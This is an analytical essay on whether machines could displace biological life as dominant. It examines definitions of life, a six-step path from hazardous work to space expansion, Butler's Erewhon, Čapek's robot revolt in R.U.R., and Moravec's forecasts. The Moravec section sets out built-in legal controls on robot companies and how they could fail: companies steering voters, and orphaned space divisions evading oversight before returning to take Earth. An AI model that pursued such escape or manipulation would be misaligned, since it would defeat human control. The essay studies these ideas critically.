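# Could machine intelligence become the dominant form of life in the universe, starting from jobs people do not want?

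## What "dominant form of life" means and what the argument has to show

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, suggested in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that machines might replace biological life as the dominant form of life. Roboticists, economists and astronomers have since developed their own versions of the idea. In one version, machines start by doing ordinary work and eventually spread far from Earth.

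The argument starts with work that kills, injures or humiliates the people who do it, which employers give to machines as soon as machines can do it. The machines earn more than they cost, so firms build more of them and improve them until they can do related jobs as well. Firms and states that use the machines outcompete those that hold back. In time the machines can do nearly any work, including the mining, power generation and manufacturing needed to make more machines, and they come to control most of the resources on Earth. They also spread through space more easily than people can, since they need neither air nor food. The argument does not require anyone to plan this outcome or the machines to revolt.

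### Whether a machine could count as life

Machine intelligence means software or robots that perceive, plan and act, including simulated human minds. Whether any of it could be a form of life depends on how life is defined, and biologists have never agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* reports perhaps thousands of competing definitions and no sign of consensus.

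The usual working definition, from a panel that advised NASA's exobiology programme around 1992, describes life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The biochemist Gerald Joyce, a panel member, printed the phrase in a book foreword in 1994 and has been credited with it ever since, though he disclaims the credit. Mullen (2013), in *Forming a Definition for Life*, interviewed him about the wording. The panel discussed whether life has to be chemical. Simulating life in computers was new at the time, and the panel's planning document encouraged it insofar as it helped the study of chemical life. But Joyce said the panel kept to chemistry because NASA did not expect to find supercomputers on Mars or Titan. The word "chemical" therefore reflects what NASA was looking for and is weak evidence about what life has to be. Mullen's introduction to the interview omits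 the word "chemical" from the definition.

Without that word, machines are no longer ruled out from the start. They still have to be capable of Darwinian evolution and sustain themselves, and they meet the first requirement much better than the second.

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some inherited traits lead to more copies than others. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect success (inheritance), and some kinds leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for a cultural one. Selection does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

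Commercial software arguably meets all three conditions already. Versions differ, a new version takes most of its code from an old one, and users copy some versions far more than others. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines people who carry AI devices and whose children receive devices with copies of the parents' algorithms. Rainey argues that this copying is all the reproduction the devices need, and that person and device could in time evolve as one unit. Natural selection may not even require reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* replaces inheritance with memory, which it defines as stability over time in how variation is distributed. By that definition, a machine network that has no offspring and only replaces its parts might count as evolving by natural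 selection. In all these cases people may still do the selecting, which would make the process closer to domestication. Biologists can calculate how far selection shifts a trait with the Price equation.

"Self-sustaining" is harder to satisfy. Joyce takes it to mean that a system must contain all the information it needs to evolve, though it can still need food, as every organism does. By this test, a virus is not alive, because its genome evolves only inside a host cell. RNA in a test tube is not alive either, even though it evolves by natural selection, because the enzymes that copy it come from living things. Lewontin had cited such experiments as clear proof that selection works on molecules. In one, a chemical slowed the copying of RNA, and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 minutes for the ordinary type.

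Present software is in much the same position, because people supply its chips and electricity and much of the knowledge that goes into the next version. *Life, synthetic biology and risk* (Benner, 2010) gives the panelists' plainer explanation that life must not depend on an intelligent being, "a gardener or a keeper", for its sustenance. Taken strictly, this could exclude broiler chickens. Joyce allows the puppeteer to be counted as part of the system if the puppeteer also evolves. People and machines together would then qualify, as a virus and its host cell do, but machines would not be a separate form of life that could become dominant. So if "chemical" is dropped from the definition, whether machines qualify on their own depends on their independence rather than their materials.

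The evolutionary half of the definition would, oddly, exclude machines that designed their successors, because Darwinian mutation has no foresight. Benner accepts that humans who wrote chosen improvements into their children's genes would also stop being life by this definition. A single enormous machine with no population around it would face the same problem as a mule, which cannot reproduce. In *Defining ‘Life’*, Cleland and Chyba (2002) use the mule as an objection to Darwinian definitions in general.

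Some researchers have tried to define life without mentioning materials. In *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, Stepney (2025) requires a living being to continually make and maintain itself, pursue its own goals, and adapt to changing circumstances. A whole living system must also keep producing novelty. Stepney judges that no software yet meets all these requirements, though some systems are arguably alive in part. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that no software ever could, because a running program is a machine, and the causes of a machine's components lie in its surroundings, whereas the cause of every component of an organism lies within the organism. Stepney notes that the first formal model of self-making systems was computational, reports that the dispute continues, and assumes that virtual life is possible.

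Cleland and Chyba think it is premature to define life. Before molecular theory, people could not define water as H₂O and could only argue about which of its visible properties were essential. Biology still lacks a comparable theory of life. This seems right, but the argument about machines can still hold. If machines turn out not to be alive, the conclusion becomes that life has lost its dominance to something else, and people would have no less reason to care.

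### Four measures of dominance

One form of life dominates another in a region if it holds most of the energy and matter there, makes most of the decisions, and can persist without the other. The four measures of dominance are therefore numbers or mass, energy use, control of decisions, and the ability to persist alone. On Earth today, different forms of life lead on different measures.

Bacteria rank far above humans by mass. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon and humans 0.06 billion. The bacterial figure could be off by a factor of ten, but even then bacteria would outweigh humanity a hundredfold. Plants, at 450 billion tonnes, outweigh both. Bacteria would also survive without people, as microbes did for more than three billion years. But their mass is a poor guide to their energy use,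 because around 90% of it is deep underground, where metabolism is very slow and the population can take thousands of years to replace itself. And bacteria make no decisions in the sense that matters here.

Livestock show that mass has little to do with control. These animals, mostly cattle and pigs, contain about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, more than humans and about fourteen times as much as all wild mammals. Yet people decide which of them breed, what they eat and when they die. Robots might likewise outnumber people without being dominant.

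Humans make up roughly one ten-thousandth of the living mass on Earth, but they have changed much of the rest. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the mass of wild mammals is about a sixth of what it was before the large extinctions that people contributed to, and that total plant mass has roughly halved since civilisation began. No other species has nearly as much control over decisions. Humans do badly on persistence, since they would starve without plants and could not digest or farm as they do without bacteria.

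Energy use allows a rough comparison between people and machines. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 for 2030. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs at just under 100 watts. For about 8.2 billion people that comes to some 7,000 terawatt-hours a year, so data centres used about a fifteenth as much energy as human bodies did in 2025, and on the IEA's projection would use about an eighth in 2030. The comparison is crude because data centres do plenty of work unrelated to AI, and the figure leaves out phones, factory robots and the energy used to make chips. Energy use also does not measure who is in control. The world consumed 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*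 (2026), about four times what human bodies use, and people direct nearly all of it, including the data centres' share.

Mass and energy are the easiest of the four to measure but the least informative. The argument needs machines to control decisions and to persist without people. If machines made every important decision but relied on human technicians for spare parts, those technicians would have a good deal of leverage.

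### The six steps

The path from an unpleasant job to expansion beyond Earth has six steps, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. **Entry into a niche.** An economic niche is a kind of work in which a machine earns more than it costs, so that people keep making and improving it. Repeat purchases by employers who spend their own money are good evidence. A demonstration, or a pilot project that lives on a grant, is not.

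2. **Widening to other work.** The same machine, or a direct descendant of it, moves into a different job. The evidence to look for is a line of descent in which income or know-how from the old job paid for the new one. Plenty of successful machines never widen: the dishwasher has been washing dishes for over a century.

3. **General ability.** One system takes up unfamiliar work without a redesign and does it about as well as a competent paid worker. Success on a long list of separate tasks is weaker evidence than success on tasks its makers did not foresee. Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, have come closer to this than any earlier machine.

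4. **Independence.** Machines power, repair and copy themselves without human labour or expertise. Joyce's question about where the information sits applies here, and so does an engineer's measure called closure, the share of a factory's own parts, by mass, that it can make from local materials. A factory that makes 95% of its parts and imports the chips still depends on whoever makes the chips.

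5. **Control of resources.** Machines decide how people's energy, land and money are used, and people can no longer take the decisions back. That last condition is what separates control from delegation. A thermostat runs the heating, and its owner can still turn it off. Evidence would be cases in which owners, courts or governments tried to reverse a machine's decision and failed.

6. **Expansion beyond Earth.** Machines gather energy and material elsewhere and build more machines there, without supplies from home. The probes that space agencies have sent out so far do not count, since none of them has built another.

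The order is not sacred. People could cede control of resources to machines that still need human mechanics, and a factory could in principle copy itself without much general ability. But the full conclusion needs all six, and a chain of uncertain steps is weaker than its weakest link. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, each on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. Then:

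0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

Each step in this example has a probability of at least 0.5, but the chain as a whole has only about one chance in ten. The numbers are invented, but they show where evidence would be most useful. Being certain that machines will enter a niche would raise the overall probability only from 0.103 to 0.108, so no number of successful factory robots can establish the conclusion. Raising the probability of independence from 0.5 to 0.9 would nearly double the overall probability.

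Such a product can also mislead in the other direction, because it gives the chance of only one route. Machines might come to control resources in some other way, such as through a war, so the overall chance that they do is higher than the chance that they do so by this route.

### Why the chain might begin with dangerous and degrading work

When a machine threatens a job that people enjoy or that gives them status, the people who hold it resist, and customers and voters often take their side. Few will argue that workers should keep breathing silica dust or defusing bombs by hand. People may well defend the wages from such jobs, but an employer can sometimes meet that objection by transferring the workers or paying them.

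Employers also have a financial reason to use machines for dangerous work. They already pay extra to fill hazardous jobs (economists call the supplement a compensating wage differential), and they bear the cost of insurance, protective equipment and accidents. A machine can therefore be worth buying for this work even if it would be too slow or expensive to justify buying for an office. The financial case is weaker for degrading work. People with few alternatives often do it for low pay, so employers have little reason to buy an expensive machine. The pressure to automate this work comes more from high turnover and the fear of scandal, so machines may have to become quite cheap before employers use them for it.

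## Samuel Butler's machines and Karel Čapek's robots

Butler's argument covers machinery in general and does not single out dangerous or degrading work. In 1863 he owned a sheep run in New Zealand and had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. That June the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, published his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" under the name Cellarius (reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler, 1914). Others had already compared inventions with species, but Butler also asked which species would end up in charge. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, quotes one earlier comparison by the American botanist Asa Gray, who imagined in 1860 how boats would diversify if they could breed.

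### The argument of 1863

Without its jokes, the letter comes down to four premises:

1. Machines improve far faster than human bodies do.
2. People choose which machines to build more of, and they choose the useful ones.
3. Machines that regulate themselves are more useful, and machines that could reproduce would be more useful still, so people will work towards both.
4. As machines improve, people depend on them more, and more people spend their lives tending them.

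Butler concludes that machines will one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

To support his first premise, Butler compares the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat. No animal had changed nearly as much in the same time. For the second, he adapts Darwin's theory, writing that usefulness to people has "played that part among machines which natural selection has performed" among plants and animals. Strictly speaking, this is domestication, because people decide which variants to copy.

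Butler's machines become a threat by being useful and need no motive, whereas in many later stories a machine must first hate people or want power. A mill owner buys a better loom because it makes cheaper cloth, and his rival then has to buy one too. Neither owner wants machines to rule. When Butler writes that machines "serve that they may rule", he is describing the result of many such purchases as if it were a plan.

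Butler's argument is weakest where it moves from dependence to rule. People depend on wheat without being ruled by it. Butler needed a reason why people could not change course, and he hardly gives one in the letter. He ends it by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

Butler gave a reason nine years later in *Erewhon* (Butler, 1872), a satirical novel whose narrator discovers an unknown country that has given up most machinery. Three chapters are mostly "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to do so. Its fictional author argues that people are not free to stop improving machines, because anyone who stops is "left behind in the race of competition" and may die as a result. He is answering the objection that people must remain the masters because a machine that stops serving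 them goes out of use. AI researchers now apply much the same selection argument to competing firms and states.

The treatise's author makes a similar point about a train driver. The driver can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but he will please to do so only where his employers have told him to, because they provide his food and warmth. The author then asks whether the people who drive the driver are any freer. (The narrator leaves out the answer as too obscure.)

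If competition leaves people no choice, then nobody is really in control of the result, but this does not show that the machines are, as Butler needs it to. A loom does not determine what the mill does. To control resources, machines would have to make the decisions themselves, and the machines of 1872 made none beyond the kind a steam governor makes when it adjusts an engine's speed.

### Bees, clover and good masters

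In the treatise, Butler's fictional author also answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. He points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of it, and people could be part of the machines' system in the same way. He also argues that machines need not produce their own kind directly. A thimble never made a thimble, but a butterfly doesn't directly produce a butterfly either, since it lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar. Most ants and bees never breed, and he suggests that a few kinds of machine may likewise be fertile and make all the rest.

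Finally, the author argues that a complicated machine, such as a steam engine, is more like "a city or society" than one individual. Special machines breed each part, and others put the parts together. *Babbage Meets Darwin* identifies this as an early account of collective reproduction, in which a varied group of machines reproduces even though no single member can copy itself.

This answer works well for evolution, because Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't specify who does the copying. It is much less helpful on whether machines could become independent of people. Red clover would die out without bumblebees, and on Butler's account machines would die out without people.

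Butler relies on this weakness when he predicts how machines will treat people. In the 1863 letter he expects humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and to live rather better than they do now. Machines will need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young, and so will look after them as farmers look after stock. The comparison is less comforting than he makes it sound, since it includes animals raised for meat, a practice he says benefits them. Machines would also have this reason to look after people only while they needed them. Horses lost most of their employment once engines could do the work, and people then bred far fewer of them. Butler expects people to work towards machines that reproduce without help, and success would remove his reason for expecting machines to be kind.

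By 1872 Butler had given this prediction to people whom the treatise's author despises. They say that most people will accept any arrangement that provides better food and clothing at a lower price, and that the change will be too gradual to shock anyone. The author replies only that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that his remotest ancestors were anything but human, and that he feels the same about his descendants. Butler is mocking readers who rejected Darwin for the same reason, but he leaves the case for comfortable submission unanswered.

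### The mangle and the 271 years

The treatise's author asks the Erewhonians to destroy everything invented in the previous 300 years. He would have preferred 500, and warns that less than 300 will be insufficient. He cannot ask them to destroy every machine, because he calculates that humanity would be extinct in six weeks without tools, clothes or any knowledge of mechanics.

According to Butler, all parties in Erewhon agreed on the limit of 271 years after several years of wrangling about a kind of mangle, a roller machine for pressing laundry that washerwomen used a great deal. They finally ruled that the mangle was dangerous, and the limit was just long enough to ban it.

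Gillott (2011), in *Death by Mangle*, asks why Butler picked the mangle. In Victorian fiction a mangle often keeps a poor woman out of the workhouse, though owning one was a mark of shame. Gillott therefore reads the ban as a comment on the Poor Law of 1834, which pushed the poor into workhouses, and this seems plausible. Gillott also sees a eugenic purpose in the ban, since mangling gave a living to people whom eugenicists considered unfit. This is harder to accept, because in the novel the writer who fears that machines will preserve the unfit is the one who defends machines and loses the argument.

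Any other cut-off would have been just as arbitrary. The treatise's author says he fears no existing machine, only what machines are quickly becoming, so the Erewhonians can learn little about the danger from a particular machine's age. He also defines a machine as only a "device" and counts an eggshell as one, which gives them no natural place to stop. The lever survived the purge, although Butler had derived the whole mechanical kingdom from it in his 1863 letter. A slightly shorter limit would have spared the mangle and left Erewhon about as safe. Anyone trying to date the origin of machine dominance will have the same difficulty.

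The ban led to a civil war that is said to have killed half the population. The opponents of machines used every known improvement in weapons and invented several more. Even people fighting to abolish machines needed them to fight, which supports the treatise's point about competition better than anything in the treatise.

### How seriously Butler meant it

Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872, soon after *Erewhon* came out, because some critics had thought the machine chapters mocked the *Origin*. He called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel he had wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd idea plausible. His hidden target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity by arguing from likenesses between religion and the natural world. Butler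 later promised Darwin a copy of the second edition, in which he had set himself straight about "having intended no villainy by the machines".

The disclaimer may be slightly too strong, because Butler revered Darwin and was anxious not to offend him, and by then he had published three versions of the argument in nine years. But he had also published a reply to it, "Lucubratio Ebria", which the *Press* printed in 1865. In it, he called it a mistake to think of machines as living things that would triumph over mankind, and described them as extra limbs. He wrote that an umbrella is an organ for keeping off rain, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". Since a rich man can command more of these limbs than a poor one, Butler made a deadpan proposal to rank people by their horsepower.

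In *Erewhon*, the writer who defends machines makes this reply. Butler wrote in the preface to the 1901 edition that the idea had led him to his later theory of evolution, which he still thought sound. If he seriously held either view, it was probably this one. It implies that people and machines form a single system, much as Joyce was willing to count the puppeteer together with the puppet, and that machines could no more displace their owners than an arm could. But an arm does what its owner wants, so the reply fails if machines begin to act on decisions that their owners did not make and cannot reverse.

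### Čapek's cheapest worker

Butler said little about whose jobs machines would take. *Babbage Meets Darwin* cites an 1879 essay by the novelist George Eliot that says more about this. Its narrator expects machines to displace less skilled workers first and eventually the most skilled. Butler thought Eliot had stolen from *Erewhon*. In 1920 the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* (Čapek, 1921), short for Rossum's Universal Robots, a play about the sale of artificial workers. It was first staged the next year and introduced the word "robot", which Čapek credited to his brother Josef. An early English edition, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, translates the word as "worker", but the Czech *robota* means forced labour or drudgery.

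Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. Workers at an island factory mix the flesh in vats, spin nerves and veins in a mill, and assemble the bodies like cars. The robots would therefore pass the "chemical" test in NASA's definition of life, which Butler's steam engines fail. Old Rossum, who discovered the living material, wanted to make a complete human being from it to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, had the idea of making workers instead and left out whatever a worker could do without, such as happiness and a taste for music. Harry Domin, the factory's director, explains that the best worker is the cheapest, and the cheapest is "the one that has the least needs".

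Economists would call this lowering the subsistence cost, the least income that keeps a worker going. Čapek's robots cost $120 each, including clothes, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, a fall of about a quarter every year. Each one replaces two and a half human workers, and factories that do not buy robots go bankrupt. A robot costs at most three quarters of a cent an hour, including food. The best robots last twenty years. If one worked day and night for that long, its purchase price would come to about 0.07 cents an hour, so nearly all of the cost would be upkeep.

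The posters in Domin's office advertise the robots only as cheap. He talks about freedom from degrading work when a visitor, Helena Glory, objects to what the company is doing. He tells her that within ten years goods will cost nothing, and nobody will have to dig coal or mind someone else's machines. He still believes in this aim in the second act, when robots surround the house and he says that ending the humiliation of labour was worth attempting. Alquist, the company's builder, answers that the shareholders dreamed only of their dividend. Sympathy for people in miserable jobs gives Domin a reason to make robots, but customers buy them because they are cheap, and they buy them for pleasant jobs as well.

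Ten years pass between the opening scene and the first act. In that time, workers have risen up and smashed robots, and armed robots have killed many of the workers. Governments have bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops in the Balkans have massacred more than 700,000 people on a commander's orders, and Helena, now Domin's wife, points out that people gave those orders. The same paper reports another week without a human birth. Alquist blames idleness and pleasure, and Dr Gall, the head of research, suggests that nature has no further use for people. Neither explains much about how births would stop, and this part of the play works better as a fable than as a forecast. When Helena asks whether anyone wants to stop making robots, Gall replies that the public would lynch anyone who tried.

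Then the robots form a union in Le Havre and call on all robots to exterminate mankind, preserve the factories, mines and railways, and return to work. The managers argue about the cause while they wait to die. Gall confesses that he made a few hundred robots more like people, and that these learned to hate. He calls it his own experiment, but Helena insists he did it because she begged him to. Busman, the commercial director, calculates that only one robot in a million was of this kind and dismisses them as the cause. He blames the number of robots and the supply and demand that produced it, since every new order "added its own pebble to the avalanche".

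Busman's arithmetic does not rule out Gall's responsibility for the revolt. Radius, who leads the attack, is one of the robots Gall altered, and Gall had sold the best of them to a firm in Le Havre, where the robots' union began. A few rebels could do a great deal if the other robots followed them. It seems the revolt started because of Gall's experiment and could succeed because Busman had sold so many robots.

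### A drift and a revolt

In Butler's account, machines come to rule gradually, without anyone deciding that they should. In Čapek's play, a company sells the robots that cause the disaster, and people are defeated at a definite hour. But the revolt matters less to the outcome than it seems to, because before it begins, robots already do nearly all the work and most of the fighting, no children are being born, and the public refuses to consider going back. Even without a revolt, the people in the play would have died out within a lifetime. Busman's explanation of how this happened closely resembles the argument in Butler's "The Book of the Machines".

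A satire and a play are no evidence that any of this will happen, but they can be checked for missing steps.

| Step | Butler | Čapek |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a niche | Real: steam engines already paid their way | Supplied by the price of a robot |
| Widening to other work | Real: steam power had spread from mine pumps to mills, railways and ships | One basic design types letters, lays bricks, grows wheat and fights |
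| General ability | Assumed: he admits that machines do badly in unforeseen situations | Partial: ordinary robots learn anything but "never think of anything new" |
| Independence | Left to the distant future | Missing: the robots cannot make more robots |
| Control of resources | Argued from dependence and competition, but the Erewhonians take control back | Seized by force |
| Expansion beyond Earth | Absent | A slogan: Radius proclaims the robots "masters of the stars" |

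Butler's plot weakens his case that people would lose control of machines, because the Erewhonians do give theirs up, though they suffer terribly in doing so. They may have managed this only because, in the story, they have no rival country that kept its machines.

Čapek's robots run the production lines but still depend on people for two ingredients, which Gall makes in tiny quantities from old Rossum's manuscript. Helena burns both copies of the manuscript, hoping to close the factory so that people will have children again. Measured by mass, the robots would have been able to make close to 100% of each new robot themselves, but without the two ingredients they face extinction within about twenty years. In the last act Alquist, the only person they have spared, cannot rediscover the formula. The play ends with him sending out two robots who have fallen in love as a new Adam and Eve.

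The robots attacked without knowing that they needed people. If Butler was right about good treatment, that need should have protected the people. Domin was counting on it when he planned to sail away with the manuscript and wait a month for the robots to beg. When Alquist tells Radius that the robots will all die without people, Radius orders the robots back to work.

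## Hans Moravec's path from cleaning robots to machine industry in space

Butler placed self-reproducing machines in the distant future, and Čapek's robots faced extinction because they could not reproduce. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, tried to work out and date the steps from a profitable machine to an independent one. He knew from his own work how much robots still had to improve. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired* magazine, Platt reports that Moravec spent most of the 1970s teaching a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it reached its destination three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet.

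### From spot welding to the living-room floor

The best robots of the early 1990s had about as much computing power as an insect's nervous system and cost as much as a house. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) lists the few jobs where they were profitable: spray painting, spot-welding cars and assembling electronics. He thought these jobs mattered mainly because they encouraged research that would lead to better robots.

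Whether a machine can take over a job depends on its price as much as its ability. In *Robots Among Us* (1999), Moravec notes that a computer steering a vehicle replaces a human driver worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. Even a supercomputer that drove perfectly would have had no commercial use as a driver until its price fell fiftyfold.

Only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were in use in 1999. Most were factory carts that followed wires buried in the floor, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install. Several small companies had sold smarter robots for cleaning floors and patrolling buildings, but buyers lost interest when they found that every route change required a specialist. They also returned robots that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs. Moravec concluded that customers would tolerate a robot's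 mistakes only if it ran for six months between them.

*Rise of the Robots*, an article from the same year, sets out Moravec's plan. His laboratory would build a basketball-sized "navigation head", with cameras and a computer running at about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), and fit it to existing forklifts and floor scrubbers. Income and experience from these would lead to $1,000 home vacuum cleaners, then to models with arms for dusting and picking things up, and then to larger household robots. The plan is a clear example of the widening step, since each job would pay for the machine that does the next. *Universal Robots* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of a chapter from his book *Robot*, shows the vacuum cleaner, "Dustbot", mapping a room in three dimensions with twelve small cameras.

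### Four generations of universal robot

Moravec's goal was a universal robot that could do any simple physical job it had a program for, much as a computer can do any data-processing job it has a program for. He expected four generations of these robots and compared each generation to an animal.

| Generation | Dates | MIPS, 1993 forecast | MIPS, 1999 forecast | Comparable animal | New ability |
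|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Lizard | Finds its way around and handles everyday objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learns on the job from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of its surroundings |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Human | Reasons, and writes programs for itself and other robots |

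Each generation of robots would do on board the computing that a factory supercomputer had done for the previous one. A first-generation robot would run a program already trained at the factory by engineers. If a kitchen was too cramped for the program, the robot would fail, and its owner would have to rearrange the kitchen or get new software. A second-generation robot would make several false starts and then probably find its own solution. A third-generation robot would make its mistakes in simulation, and could learn a job by watching a person do it. People could give a fourth-generation robot an instruction as broad as "earn a living" or "make more robots", and it would work out how to do it.

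Moravec based his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain on the retina, which detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of an image, about ten times a second. A program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so he multiplied 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 to get 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million. He called the extrapolation risky.

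He spaced the generations a decade apart because he expected computers to take about that long to progress from matching one animal's brain to matching the next. The schedule is therefore a forecast of hardware, and it assumes the software will be ready at the same time. In the book's preface, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he admits that household robots had already failed to appear when he first predicted they would. He also suspects his schedule is too optimistic about the near future and too cautious about the distant future.

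### A pension from the robots

If robots ran farming and manufacturing, people would be left selling services to one another. Moravec thought they would run short of money as it accumulated in the automated industries, because service workers ultimately depend on customers who earn their money in the primary industries, and robots don't buy services. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

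His solution starts from the fact that a company can replace a worker with something more efficient, but a shareholder goes on collecting dividends until she sells. Moravec doubted that a majority without shares would tolerate being ruled by people who had inherited shares. He expected voters to tax the robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, lowering the retirement age until people were retired from birth. His example was the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do the work that robots would do.

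Moravec later gave ownership a much smaller role in his forecast. In *Rise of the Robots* he expects companies with no human employees or investors. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article about his book, describes automated companies that people own only nominally. People would depend on their power to tax, since shares would give them little or no control over such companies.

The first fully automated companies would be near cities, alongside existing firms. Without employees, they could move to cheaper sites that people avoid as too hot, too poisonous or too remote. Machines that first found work in jobs people avoid would thus later gain territory as well.

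Moravec expected the same pressures to push companies off the planet. Ordinary goods would be too cheap to earn much, so companies would have to keep inventing new ones to pay their taxes, which would require enormous research projects. Governments would heavily tax large or dangerous facilities on Earth. Companies could run them cheaply in space, because electronics work well in the sunlight and vacuum that would kill people. A small "seed" colony could grow into a large facility using material from an asteroid.

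Moravec thought that minds that kept increasing their own intelligence would be too dangerous for Earth and would have to grow in space. He applied the same rule to people who wanted to turn themselves into powerful robots. They would give up their legal standing as humans, including the vote and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home elsewhere.

### Controls that need people nearby

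Moravec proposed three main controls on the robot companies. First, only people could vote. He saw little wrong with this because engineers could build robots to enjoy serving. Second, governments would require each company's controlling software to contain the law. Powerful reasoning modules would make the company's plans, but much simpler modules would determine which outcomes it pursued, and programmers would write corporate law and human rights into these simpler modules. Third, "police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any that broke the law, by refusing to trade with it or by force. Antitrust rules would break up companies that grew too large.

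On Earth these controls would support one another. Companies would need human customers for income and would pay taxes that human voters set. Machines of similar intelligence would police the companies, which is probably the best feature of the scheme because people would not have to outwit a rogue company themselves.

Moravec's own account of how the companies would compete weakens his case that voters could keep them in check. To win customers, the companies would build ever more detailed models of human psychology and then steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also voters, and Moravec does not explain why a company that could influence what they buy could not also influence how they vote.

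Moravec did not expect the controls to last in space. The space division of a healthy company would still answer to its parent on Earth. But if the parent went bankrupt, the division would have no customers, taxes or voters to deal with. Its built-in laws would rarely apply, and they would matter less and less as it redesigned itself. Moravec called both these orphaned divisions and the people who had left Earth to become robots "Exes". They would compete for material and energy, and the successful ones would often absorb those that fell behind. Their basic principles would vary and pass from one Ex to another, and the more effective versions would spread. That meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Domestication would also end at this point, because people would no longer choose which variants survived.

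Moravec still hoped that Exes would behave decently. Beings that live for ever and can remember billions of others have good reason to protect their reputations, because cheats would find few partners. This is a fair argument about how Exes would treat one another, but it is weaker about how they would treat people on Earth, who would have little to trade.

When Platt said the whole system seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said everything would depend on how well people designed the machines and their laws. But he expected the machines in space to outgrow those on Earth and eventually to want the planet. He did not think humanity would last long after that, and he predicted that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

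In Moravec's version, machines expand beyond Earth before they take control of its resources. People could keep every company on Earth obedient and still lose the planet to machines from a research station that a bankrupt company had abandoned on an asteroid. Moravec suggested extending the police clauses to planetary defence, but the defending machines, held back by taxes and laws, would face machines without those limits.

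### The forecast in December 2026

Moravec's most accurate forecast was for computing power. *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review of his book, reports that its charts pointed to computers reaching 100 trillion instructions per second, his estimate for the human brain, by about 2020. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. The comparison is loose, because a graphics chip does the same few operations on many numbers at once. Still, an error of about five years is small for a forecast made in the 1990s.

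He was also right about vacuum cleaners. In 1998 he expected small home models by 2005, and iRobot started selling its Roomba in 2002. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports in *service robots see global growth boom* that close to 20 million consumer robots were sold in 2024, most of them for household tasks such as cleaning floors. But the first Roombas were much simpler than Dustbot. They had no map, and changed direction when they bumped into the furniture. They were commercially viable without the spatial sense that was supposed to lead to the next machine, and for two decades robot vacuum cleaners mostly led to improved models rather than new kinds of robots.

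Moravec expected that by 2010 a universal robot would be able to do almost any simple chore. None had arrived by then, and the closest equivalent today is the humanoid robot. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the first count of humanoids by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which found that 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many of them did no productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to collect training data. Carmakers' pilot projects used a few robots each, or at most a few dozen. By comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026).

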